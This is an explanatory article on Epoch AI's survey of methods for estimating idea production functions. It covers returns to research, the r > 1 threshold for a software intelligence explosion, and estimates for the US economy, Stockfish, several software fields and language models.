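# Estimating idea production: Epoch AI's survey of methods for measuring returns to research

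## What are the returns to research, and why does it matter whether they exceed one?

An idea production function is a formula that relates the rate of new progress to research effort and the progress already made. Economists use these functions to explain why economies grow and to work out how much a society should spend on research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is a survey of methods for fitting them to data, written at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. It applies the methods to the productivity of the US economy, the chess engine Stockfish and four other kinds of software.

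Most of the survey is about statistics, but its readers in AI have mainly wanted its estimates of the returns to software research. If AI systems come to do the research that improves them, better AI will lead to more research, which will lead to better AI again. Whether that loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much progress a given increase in research effort produces. Nobody has good data on this for frontier AI, and software research is perhaps the closest substitute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI systems that match or exceed people, describes the survey as the most detailed empirical work so far on the returns to software research.

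### The Jones law of motion

The survey works throughout with one formula, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is output, the productivity or efficiency that research raises. For a whole economy, this can be total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For a program, it can be software efficiency, which is how little computation the program needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to an earlier version. I is research input, which can be measured in researchers, spending or experiments run. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The left-hand side is a growth rate, so an increase from 100 to 110 is equivalent to one from 1,000 to 1,100.

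Jones revised the model in Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), in which the stock of human capital determines the rate of growth. In the notation above, Romer's model has β equal to 0 and λ equal to 1, so growth is proportional to research input, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the rate of progress. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that this "scale effect" conflicts with the record of the industrialised countries, where research effort had risen for decades without a corresponding rise in growth. His version lets past progress slow down later progress. Economists have since applied it to single technologies too, including computer hardware, crops and medicines.

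The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Suppose a programmer wants to speed up a program. On the first afternoon, she finds a loop that does the same sum a thousand times, and deleting it halves the running time. The next halving takes a week, and the one after that needs a new algorithm. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort can sustain if β = 1, but lowers it by only 16 percent if β = 0.25. Ord (2026) calls this effect "fishing-out" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If β were negative, every advance would make the next percentage gain easier, as a better microscope might.

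The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more effort is applied at the same time. Doubling the effort may not double the speed, because researchers can get in each other's way, and two laboratories may spend the same year on the same discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ = 1, there is no such effect, and doubling the input doubles the speed. If λ = 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the speed by only 1.41, and it takes four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. Ten researchers would then make as much progress in one year as a single researcher would in a little over three.

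The survey's main quantity is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Erdil and colleagues take their name for it, "returns to research effort", from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Suppose that A and I both grow at steady rates. The left-hand side of the Jones law is then constant, so A^(−β) · I^λ must be constant too, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I. Output therefore grows r times as fast as input, so each doubling of research input yields r doublings of output. With r = 0.5, research input has to double twice for output to double once.

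In an ordinary economy with r below one, output keeps growing as long as the number of researchers does, but more slowly than research effort. One becomes a critical value for r when output feeds back into input.

### What happens when AI does the research

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Epoch AI calls this a "software singularity". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software is worth considering alone because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

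The threshold takes only a few lines to derive, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the simplest version. Let A be the amount of human-equivalent research that a given quantity of computation yields, and let AI systems do all the research. Research input is then c · A, where c is the stock of hardware. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting c · A in place of I gives

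growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (c · A)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c do not change, the sign of λ − β determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as A grows. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r exceeds 1 and the growth rate rises every time A rises, without limit in the equation. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises. At exactly r = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

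Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, because the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times what it was at the same point in the previous doubling. The table shows the doubling times for three invented cases, each with a first doubling of twelve months.

| λ | β | r | Ratio of successive doubling times | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.84 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6.0 |
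| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.93 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7, 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 12, 17.0, 24.0, 33.9, 48.0 |

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the doubling time halves after every four doublings. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 12/(1 − 0.84), or about 75 months, so the equation gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity a little over six years after the start.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the tenth doubling takes more than 22 years. Epoch AI calls such cases a "fizzle", a term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The term is a little too strong here, because progress never stops. A grows with the square of time, which is faster than linear growth but slower than any exponential.

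The two cases with r = 2 differ only in the size of their exponents, but the second takes about fifteen years to reach infinity, while the first takes six. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how fast. The gap between the exponents is λ · (1 − 1/r), so a small λ keeps it small however large r is. The constants θ and c set the length of the first doubling but don't affect whether progress accelerates.

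Nobody in this literature expects an actual infinity. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits, but they are uncertain how far off those limits are. Ord compares hyperbolic growth to the early part of an S-shaped curve, because the equation may fit well across many orders of magnitude and then fail. He also shows that the infinity depends partly on the choice of formula. If A increased at a rate proportional to A · log A, growth would eventually outrun every exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote. The Jones law doesn't allow this middle case, because any acceleration under it leads to infinity.

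Researchers mean different things by "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training hardware. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. An r just above 1 would meet the first definition of an intelligence explosion, taken literally, but could easily fail to meet Chan and colleagues' definition, since r might fall below 1 again before progress had sped up much.

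The threshold of one also assumes that doubling A doubles research input. This is true by construction if A measures how efficiently a company can run a given AI system. It is much less obvious if A measures how efficiently a company can train one, because more efficient training yields more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues call the step from capability to an effective number of researchers potentially questionable. In Cunningham and colleagues' more general model, the strength of the feedback loop is a product of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Applied to the Jones law, this means that acceleration requires λ times the elasticity of research input with respect to A to exceed β. If that elasticity were 0.5, so that doubling A raised effective research input by only 41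 percent, r would have to exceed 2.

### When output also buys machines

Fixed hardware is a severe restriction, and in an appendix Erdil and colleagues model an economy without that restriction. Output Y equals A · K^α, where K is capital and α is its exponent. The economy reinvests part of its output, so capital grows in proportion to Y. Capital also serves as the research input, as it would if machines did the research.

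If everything grows at steady exponential rates, capital and output grow at the same rate, g. By the production formula, g equals the growth rate of A plus α · g, and by the Jones law, A grows at r · g. So g = r · g + α · g, which is possible with positive growth only if r + α = 1. Growth is hyperbolic when r + α exceeds 1 and polynomial, like the square of time in the example above, when it is below 1. If α is zero, the threshold is r = 1, as before.

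If α = 0.4, for example, an r just over 0.6 is enough for explosive growth, because a technical advance raises A directly and also increases output, which funds more machines to do research. A software-only explosion adds no machines, so efficiency gains alone must outpace diminishing returns, which requires an r above one. An r of 0.8 would therefore rule out a software-only explosion but would still be ample for explosive growth in an economy that reinvested its output, though that economy could grow no faster than people or robots could build the machines.

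The derivation assumes that research consists only of thinking. AI research also needs experiments, and Epoch AI points out that better software may do little to reduce the computation they use. If so, the condition r > 1 is too lenient, which is another reason to think the requirement is harder to meet with software alone.

### Earlier estimates of β and λ

Economists had been estimating both exponents for decades before the survey, though seldom in its notation. Many write φ for 1 − β, so that φ = 1 means ideas are not getting harder to find. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses γ and θ for the two exponents, and Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β. Some writers on AI define r as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In steady growth this equals λ/β, because cumulative and current effort then double together. If effort stays constant, the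 cumulative definition gives 1/β in the long run, which equals λ/β only when λ is 1.

Two meta-analyses statistically combine the results of older studies. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found that φ, the effect of existing knowledge on the production of new knowledge, averaged "less than but close to one", which puts β slightly above zero. The average was lower in studies restricted to rich countries and in studies that measured knowledge by something other than the stock of patents. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), reported a confidence interval for φ whose upper end was above one, so β could be zero, as in Romer's model, or even negative.

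For λ, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average of around 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results. A λ of 0.2 implies so much stepping on toes that doubling research input would speed up progress by only 15 percent, and doubling the speed would take 32 times the input. It would also limit any explosion, because λ − β could not exceed 0.2 unless β is negative, so each doubling of A would take at least 87 percent as long as the last.

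Results vary widely across the individual studies behind such averages. The table of earlier results in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* includes values of φ as low as 0.02 and as high as 1.44, which correspond to β values of 0.98 and −0.44. Results can also differ within a single study. In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, Porter and Stern (2000) counted the patents that the US patent office granted to foreign establishments. They found that a country's research productivity rose in proportion to its own stock of ideas, as Romer had assumed, but stayed level or fell as the worldwide stock grew.

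Dividing the average λ by the average β gives a nearly worthless estimate of r, because β is so close to zero that small changes in it shift r a lot. If λ is 0.2, r is 2 when β is 0.1 and 0.8 when β is 0.25. The units are also wrong, since a patent is not a unit of research capacity, and doubling a country's stock of patents does not double its supply of researchers in the way that doubling an AI system's running efficiency would.

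## How can the returns be estimated, and what happens when the methods are tried on the US economy?

Fitting the Jones law requires yearly figures for output and research input. For their first case study, Erdil and colleagues used figures for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. These came from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2020), which is probably the best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive. The paper reports that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while total factor productivity (TFP) growth slowed somewhat, so growth per unit of research effort fell 41-fold.

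### Deciding what to measure

Bloom's team also wanted to study the price of light, which has fallen enormously, but gave up because they could not work out how to add together all the research behind the fall. That research included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Most technologies have some version of this problem. If the input series leaves out a neighbouring field, better laboratory equipment or the computers that run the experiments, the researchers in the series get credit for progress that came from elsewhere.

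The series can also be too narrow or too broad. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing. For example, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, rose 18-fold across about forty firms between 1971 and 2014. For Intel alone it rose 347-fold, since Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

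Data on research spending are easier to find than headcounts, but doubling spending does not buy twice as much research if it drives up researchers' wages. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by a wage to get the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. In an example from Clancy's OECD essay *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry spends $20 million on research in a year when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in a year when they earn $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. This number differs from a headcount because some of the money goes to equipment and materials.

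For the whole economy, the spending figure is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes books, music and films. The wage is the average income of men with at least four years of college. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, in which case this wage rises too slowly and the estimated number of effective researchers rises too fast. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the wage. They also argue that dividing by wages corrects for falling talent among researchers, because weaker researchers earn less. Erdil and colleagues are less sure, and cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that such corrections may not fully capture the gap between the average researcher and the next one hired.

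Output poses a different problem because nobody observes TFP directly. Economists infer it by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from economic growth, so their estimate changes whenever they revise either contribution. If they attribute more growth to education, less is left for TFP. If they attribute some of the remainder to better allocation of workers and machines, less of it can come from new ideas, and the estimate of r falls. Erdil and colleagues cite China as a case where the uncertainty is huge. Bosworth and Collins (2008) estimate that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004, while Feenstra and colleagues (2015), who start from a higher estimate of Chinese output in 1978, get a figure near zero. US statistics are much less controversial, but the US series has the same weakness in principle.

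### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The naive method needs only two numbers. Since output grows r times as fast as research input in steady growth, dividing one growth rate by the other gives an estimate of r:

r = g_A/g_I

where g_A and g_I are the growth rates of output and research input. US TFP grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15 percent, so r ≈ 1.41/5.15 ≈ 0.27. At those rates, research input doubles about every 14 years and TFP about every 49. By the time productivity has doubled once, research effort has grown almost thirteenfold.

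Bloom and colleagues reached a similar figure with a slightly different method. They assumed that λ = 1, which makes growth per researcher proportional to A^(−β) under the Jones law. They then estimated β by dividing the fall in the logarithm of growth per researcher by the rise in the logarithm of TFP. This gave β ≈ 3.1, and so r ≈ 1/3.1 ≈ 0.32. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the approximations bias β by only a few percent here, but they advise against the method because the error can be much larger on other data.

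Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 for convenience and defend the choice. They argue that dividing by wages already allows for one source of diminishing returns, and that researchers should get in each other's way less when their numbers grow gradually than when they double suddenly. There is also no agreed alternative. A lower λ would make the decline in research productivity less steep but would not reverse it. Even halving the growth rate of research effort leaves a clear fall.

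The naive method is exact when input and output both grow exponentially. It also works fairly well if research input keeps rising and λ is large, because most of the progress then comes from the most recent and largest research effort. It can go badly wrong when λ is small. If λ = 0, research input has no effect and the true r is zero, but dividing one growth rate by the other still gives a positive number, as it would for any two rising series, such as TFP and the number of television channels.

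Uncertainty about the input series also carries over to the estimate of r. Transistor counts grew at about 35 percent a year and research effort across the chip industry at about 6.8 percent, which gives an r of about 5. Using only Intel's research, which grew at 13.6 percent, gives an r of about 2.6. Both figures are far above one, even though chips are one of the main examples in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* These results are consistent because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and r can still be large if β is small relative to λ.

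### Regression

With yearly data it should be possible to estimate β and λ separately. The simplest way is to take logarithms of both sides of the Jones law, which turns its exponents into the coefficients of a straight-line equation:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I + error

Standard linear regression finds the values of log θ, β and λ that minimize the sum of squared errors, with each year as one observation. A year with more researchers than usual for its level of TFP should also have faster growth than usual, and the size of that difference indicates λ.

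The method fails on the US data because it takes the logarithm of TFP growth, and TFP sometimes fell, as it did between 1976 and 1983. A negative number has no logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Years of very slow growth also cause trouble. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 0.01 percent is as far below 1 percent as 1 percent is below 100 percent, so a trivial measurement error in a stagnant year could greatly change the overall estimate.

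Averaging over longer periods would remove most of the negative growth rates. But the equation treats research input as roughly constant within each period, which is less accurate as the periods get longer, and 66 years contain only six full decades. Erdil and colleagues consider averaging an unprincipled fix and did not run the regression on US TFP.

### Maximum likelihood

They turned instead to a version of the Jones law that includes luck. Each year's change in TFP has two parts. The drift is the progress that the law predicts from the level of TFP and the amount of research. The diffusion is a random push up or down. Over four years, the drift adds up to about four times its one-year size, but the random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total only doubles. TFP can therefore fall in a bad year and still rise over a decade.

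In this model, adding researchers has the same effect as letting more time pass. If extra researchers double the expected progress in a year, that year also includes two years' worth of random variation, so the typical deviation from expected progress is 1.41 times as large. Erdil and colleagues chose this noise structure partly because it is mathematically consistent, and they warn that a different choice can change the estimates substantially.

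For any values of β, λ, θ and the size of the noise, the model assigns a probability to each of the 66 year-to-year changes in TFP. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that make all the changes together most probable. Erdil and colleagues then refitted the model to 100 randomly resampled versions of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, to see how precise those values were. The table shows the results beside the earlier estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

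| Method | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | not estimated | not estimated | 0.27 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.42 (2.51) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.245 (17.4) |
| Maximum likelihood, only resamples with λ above zero | not reported | not reported | 0.251 (0.056) |

The standard error on r is as large as 17.4 because r is one uncertain number divided by another, and the ratio can take almost any value when a resample puts β close to zero. Erdil and colleagues note that the true standard error is infinite, so a second run of 100 resamples could easily have produced a quite different figure. Six of the 100 resamples had a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Leaving those out as unrealistic gives a median r of 0.251 with a standard error of only 0.056, which is compatible with the 0.32 of Bloom and colleagues and far below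 one.

### Why β and λ cannot be separated

The estimate of the ratio is much more precise than the estimate of either exponent because TFP and research input rose together. If they had grown at perfectly steady rates of 1.41 and 5.15 percent, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 would fit the data exactly, and so would a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.83, or any other pair with the same ratio. A higher λ means that the growing number of researchers speeds up progress more, but the correspondingly higher β means that the growing difficulty of research slows it more, so the resulting growth is the same.

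Only departures from the trend can distinguish these cases, such as a decade in which research stagnated while TFP went on rising. The US data contain few of them. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between two explanatory variables multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ² when the aim is to estimate their effects separately. For the US data this gives

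67 × (1 − 0.974²) = 67 × 0.051 ≈ 3.4

For this purpose, 67 years of data therefore provide about as much information as three independent observations, and the model has four unknowns. Collecting more data would not help much, because if the correlation stayed the same, it would take about 1,300 years of annual figures to match the information in 67 uncorrelated observations. A better fitting procedure cannot solve the problem either, because the data don't contain the missing information.

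### Does the data show that research matters at all?

λ is so uncertain that it might be zero. Erdil and colleagues tested this by comparing the best fit with λ free to vary against the best fit with λ fixed at zero. The p-value was 0.13, which means that if research input had no effect on TFP, chance alone would improve the fit at least this much about 13 percent of the time. The bootstrap gave a p-value of about 0.06, which is also above the usual threshold of 0.05. They conclude that Bloom and colleagues' data provide only weak evidence that the research measure affects TFP.

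This is the survey's most damaging finding about earlier work, because it means these data do not support the assumption that growth in the number of researchers drove TFP growth. The estimates of 0.25 and 0.32 depend on that assumption, which now needs other grounds. The test does not show that λ is zero, however. Two standard errors either side of the estimate stretch from about −0.3 to 3.0, a range that includes the value of 1 that Bloom and colleagues assumed. The test also covers only one measure of research, made up of domestic spending and college graduates' wages, and one measure of progress.

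Timing may explain part of the weak result. The model relates each year's growth to research done in that year, but research can take decades to affect productivity. Alston and Pardey (2022) make this objection to Bloom and colleagues in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, using evidence from US agriculture, which has unusually good records. They argue that research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over a long period and gradually depreciates. Ignoring this lag matters little when comparing long-run trends, but it misaligns the short-run movements in the two series, which are the only source of information about λ on its own.

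Errors in TFP could also hide the effect of research. In a 2026 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Kimmel argue that official price indices miss much of the improvement in the quality of high-tech goods. Correcting for this strengthens the estimated link between an industry's past innovation effort and its later productivity growth. They studied industries rather than the whole economy, but their result suggests that an estimate of λ near zero could be partly due to poor statistics.

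### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The 41-fold fall in research productivity depends heavily on the input series. Research effort rose 23-fold, while the slowdown in TFP growth contributes less than a factor of two. If the measured effort had little to do with TFP, then dividing TFP growth by it means little, and the fall is not evidence that β is large.

Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in a 2021 essay that the results change under other reasonable choices of inputs, especially for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues think their own test strengthens this criticism. For chips, however, estimates based on quite different inputs all show research productivity falling. Bloom and colleagues calculated that it fell 8-fold on their most conservative measure and 26-fold on a broad one. A later reanalysis on the blog Nintil, which used only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip-making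 equipment, found that effective research rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages made almost no difference. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, as the critics say, but no plausible selection of firms seems to eliminate it.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology, such as the car, rather than from improvements to old ones, such as faster horses. Each technology could then have diminishing returns even if research as a whole did not. Clancy explains that two of Bloom and colleagues' measures span more than one technology. Years of life saved reflect a succession of new treatments, and company sales reflect whatever technologies a firm chooses to develop. Both have required more and more research for the same improvement, and later work found the same pattern in firms in China and Germany.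 The evidence from sales is suggestive rather than decisive, because sales can rise for many reasons besides research.

Part of the dispute is about what "harder" means. Clancy gives the example of US corn, where yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. The annual growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent because the same gain was being added to a larger harvest. Bloom and colleagues count that as ideas getting harder to find, while some of their critics think that steady gains from steady effort show the opposite. In the Jones law, steady absolute gains from constant effort correspond to β = 1. The estimate of 3.1 for the US economy implies that doubling TFP cuts even the absolute gain from a given research effort to less than a quarter of its previous size. If λ really were 1, then, ideas would be getting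 harder to find across the economy under either definition.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that TFP data combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. It matches US patents to records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, and the elasticity of a firm's patents with respect to its research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. However, the growth that remained after allowing for patents declined.

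Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because patent law and firms' habits change. Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all firms alike, and they find similar trends for heavily cited and "breakthrough" patents. But they acknowledge that the ideas firms never patent may matter more for growth. Their estimates do not establish cause and effect, but they do provide some independent evidence for a positive λ, which the national data lack, because firms that spend more on research tend to obtain more patents.

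Their findings barely change the estimate of r for the US economy, because r relates research to productivity regardless of what happens in between. But they change the likely explanation for its low value. If regulation, weak competition or slow adoption of new technology stops good ideas from raising productivity, then an r of 0.25 partly measures those obstacles and is a poor guide to returns in a field where people can use an improvement as soon as they find it.

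## How high are the returns in software, from chess engines to language models?

Regulation and slow adoption may lower the estimate for the US economy, but they hardly affect a chess engine, because anyone can download an improved version on the day it comes out. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is open source, so its development records are public. It has the best data of any software that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied.

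### Stockfish

When a developer proposes a change to Stockfish, a platform called Fishtest uses many computers to test whether the change makes the engine stronger. Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of tests Fishtest completes each day.

For output, they start from Elo ratings, the usual scale of playing strength in chess. They convert these ratings into efficiency using the Stockfish project's measurements of how much better an engine plays on a faster computer. A gain of ΔE rating points corresponds to multiplying efficiency by exp(ΔE/143). A version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient, because the old version would need a computer twice as fast to match it. The conversion gives 255 observations of efficiency over roughly a decade.

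In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and the engine's efficiency jumped. The noise model used for the US economy adds up many small random changes, which makes a jump of that size practically impossible, and forcing the model to fit one can distort β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a broader family of distributions for Stockfish, one that allows occasional large upward jumps. Even in simulations of the fitted model, jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon.

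The fit gives β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, with standard errors of 0.066 and 0.079. Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28 percent. The returns to research are r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1, which suggests diminishing returns but doesn't rule out the opposite. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against a software singularity, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

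Both exponents are much more precise than the ones for the US economy because testing and efficiency did not rise in step. The evidence that the input matters is also stronger, with a p-value against λ = 0 of 0.004, compared with 0.13 for the US economy. Erdil and colleagues checked the result by fitting the model to the first 80 percent of the observations and predicting the rest. The version with λ free to vary beat the version with λ fixed at zero by 2.79 nats, giving the unseen data about 16 times the probability. That is a slight advantage over some fifty observations, and it depends on where the data are split. They made sure that the 2020 jump fell in the first part because otherwise neither version would have been fitted to data with such a jump, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to give jumps a higher probability.

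The naive method divides Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by the 23 percent annual growth in the number of tests. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and well above the threshold. But in the fitted model, Stockfish was far from steady growth. With r at 0.825, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 0.825 × 23 ≈ 19 percent. When efficiency is growing at 55 percent, the rising difficulty of ideas cuts the growth rate by about 0.476 × 55 ≈ 26 percent a year, while the extra testing raises it by only 0.392 × 23 ≈ 9 percent. Growth would therefore keep slowing until it approached 19 percent. In this model, much of Stockfish's progress came from easy early gains that more testing could not have sustained.

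The direction of causation is less certain. If developers run more tests when promising ideas are around, testing and progress will rise together even if the extra tests contribute little, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If they test more when progress stalls, the estimate will be too low. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and usually address it by finding an "instrument", something that changes research input but has no other effect on progress. A donation of computers by someone with no interest in chess might qualify. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing instrument with enough data, and they warn that endogeneity could overturn their finding that testing matters.

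The input also counts computer tests rather than people. The number of tests can rise because developers have more ideas or because someone connects more machines, and the data do not distinguish these causes. They omit research outside the project, such as the earlier work on neural networks that presumably helped with the 2020 jump. An r of 0.825 is therefore closer to a return on experiments than to a return on thinking, which is what the argument about AI researchers is mostly about.

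### Estimating r from a single growth rate

For most software, nobody has a series like Stockfish's, and the best available figure is usually an average rate of improvement over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues used such figures for two branches of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning, and for SAT solvers and linear programming. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints. The input in each field is the number of different authors who published papers on it, according to the database OpenAlex.

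One growth rate cannot determine the model's four unknowns, so maximum likelihood can't estimate them. Bayesian estimation can still give an answer. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to the values under which the observed growth was likely, producing a new distribution called the posterior.

For β and λ, Erdil and colleagues chose half-Cauchy priors, which allow only positive values and have a very long upper tail. Each has a median of 1 and puts 90 percent of its probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The resulting prior for r also has a median of 1, with a 90 percent range from 0.027 to 37.5, so the top of the range is about 1,400 times the bottom. The table shows how much a single observation narrows this prior. The doubling times for the number of authors follow from the survey's naive estimates.

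| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Naive r | Posterior median of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

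The interval for computer vision spans only a factor of three. One number can't provide that much precision, so most of it must come from the assumptions, the important one being about the constant θ. Erdil and colleagues wanted steady exponential growth to be the typical outcome under the prior, so they scaled θ to make output initially grow at around r times the growth rate of input. Under that assumption, the value of r that best explains the observed growth is close to the naive estimate. The prior for r is centred on 1, and all four medians lie between 1 and the naive value. The median for linear programming, which had only about three doublings in twenty years, is closest to 1. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling of θ has a significant effect.

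If Stockfish's average growth rates had been the only data, the same procedure would probably have put its r well above 1, because the averages don't show that growth was slowing. Computer vision from 2012 to 2022 was also a young field with plenty of easy gains, so its estimated r could be too high for the same reason. A single growth rate isn't enough to check whether it is.

The SAT figure is weak for other reasons. Its r is high mainly because the number of authors grew so slowly, and a broader or narrower definition of the field could change that growth rate. The two-year doubling time for efficiency is also partly a guess. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much to SAT solving as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time of Moore's law. If efficiency had doubled every four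 years, the naive estimate would be 2.1 instead of 4.2. The interval of 1.28 to 6.90 includes none of this uncertainty.

Epoch AI wrote in its blog post on the survey that all four medians exceed 1 but that the finding is "not statistically significant". This seems to conflict with the survey's result for SAT solvers, whose whole 90 percent interval lies above 1. The caution is still reasonable, because the intervals assume that the model and the measurements are right. Epoch AI also gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other fields, which seems correct given how much the four estimates depend on their priors.

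The posterior medians of λ, which range from 1.26 to 2.14, are another reason for caution. Taken literally, they imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. They are also far above the average of 0.2 in the economic literature. The hope is that the ratio is more reliable than the exponents, as it was for the US economy.

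### Two estimates for language models

People in the debate care most about language models, and in November 2025 Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI applied the same Bayesian method to them. They measured output by the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, which they put at roughly threefold a year. They measured input by the number of papers that OpenAlex lists under both natural language processing and deep learning.

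The central estimate of r for language models was about 1.9, higher than for the other two AI fields examined, vision and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, while their intervals for vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include 1.

The number of papers is a poor measure of the effort behind language models. It leaves out the computers that researchers use for experiments, and the categories chosen for the count omit useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025.

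They assumed that software progress was steady, which allowed them to use the naive method. The work lies in constructing the input. OpenAI's spending on computation grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. These are continuously compounded rates, so 1.3 means multiplying by about 3.7 each year and 0.85 by about 2.3. To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how much each contributes to research. In a competitive market, a company should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computation and $700 million for salaries, which gives computation a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, including their shares in the company and using a broader definition of research raises it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill took 67 percent as a compromise. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is a rate of 1.1,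 so

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The compute share barely changes this estimate of r, which is 0.99 with a share of 59 percent and 0.93 with a share of 75 percent. The estimate describes research in which staff and computation grow together, so a case with fixed hardware would need a lower r.

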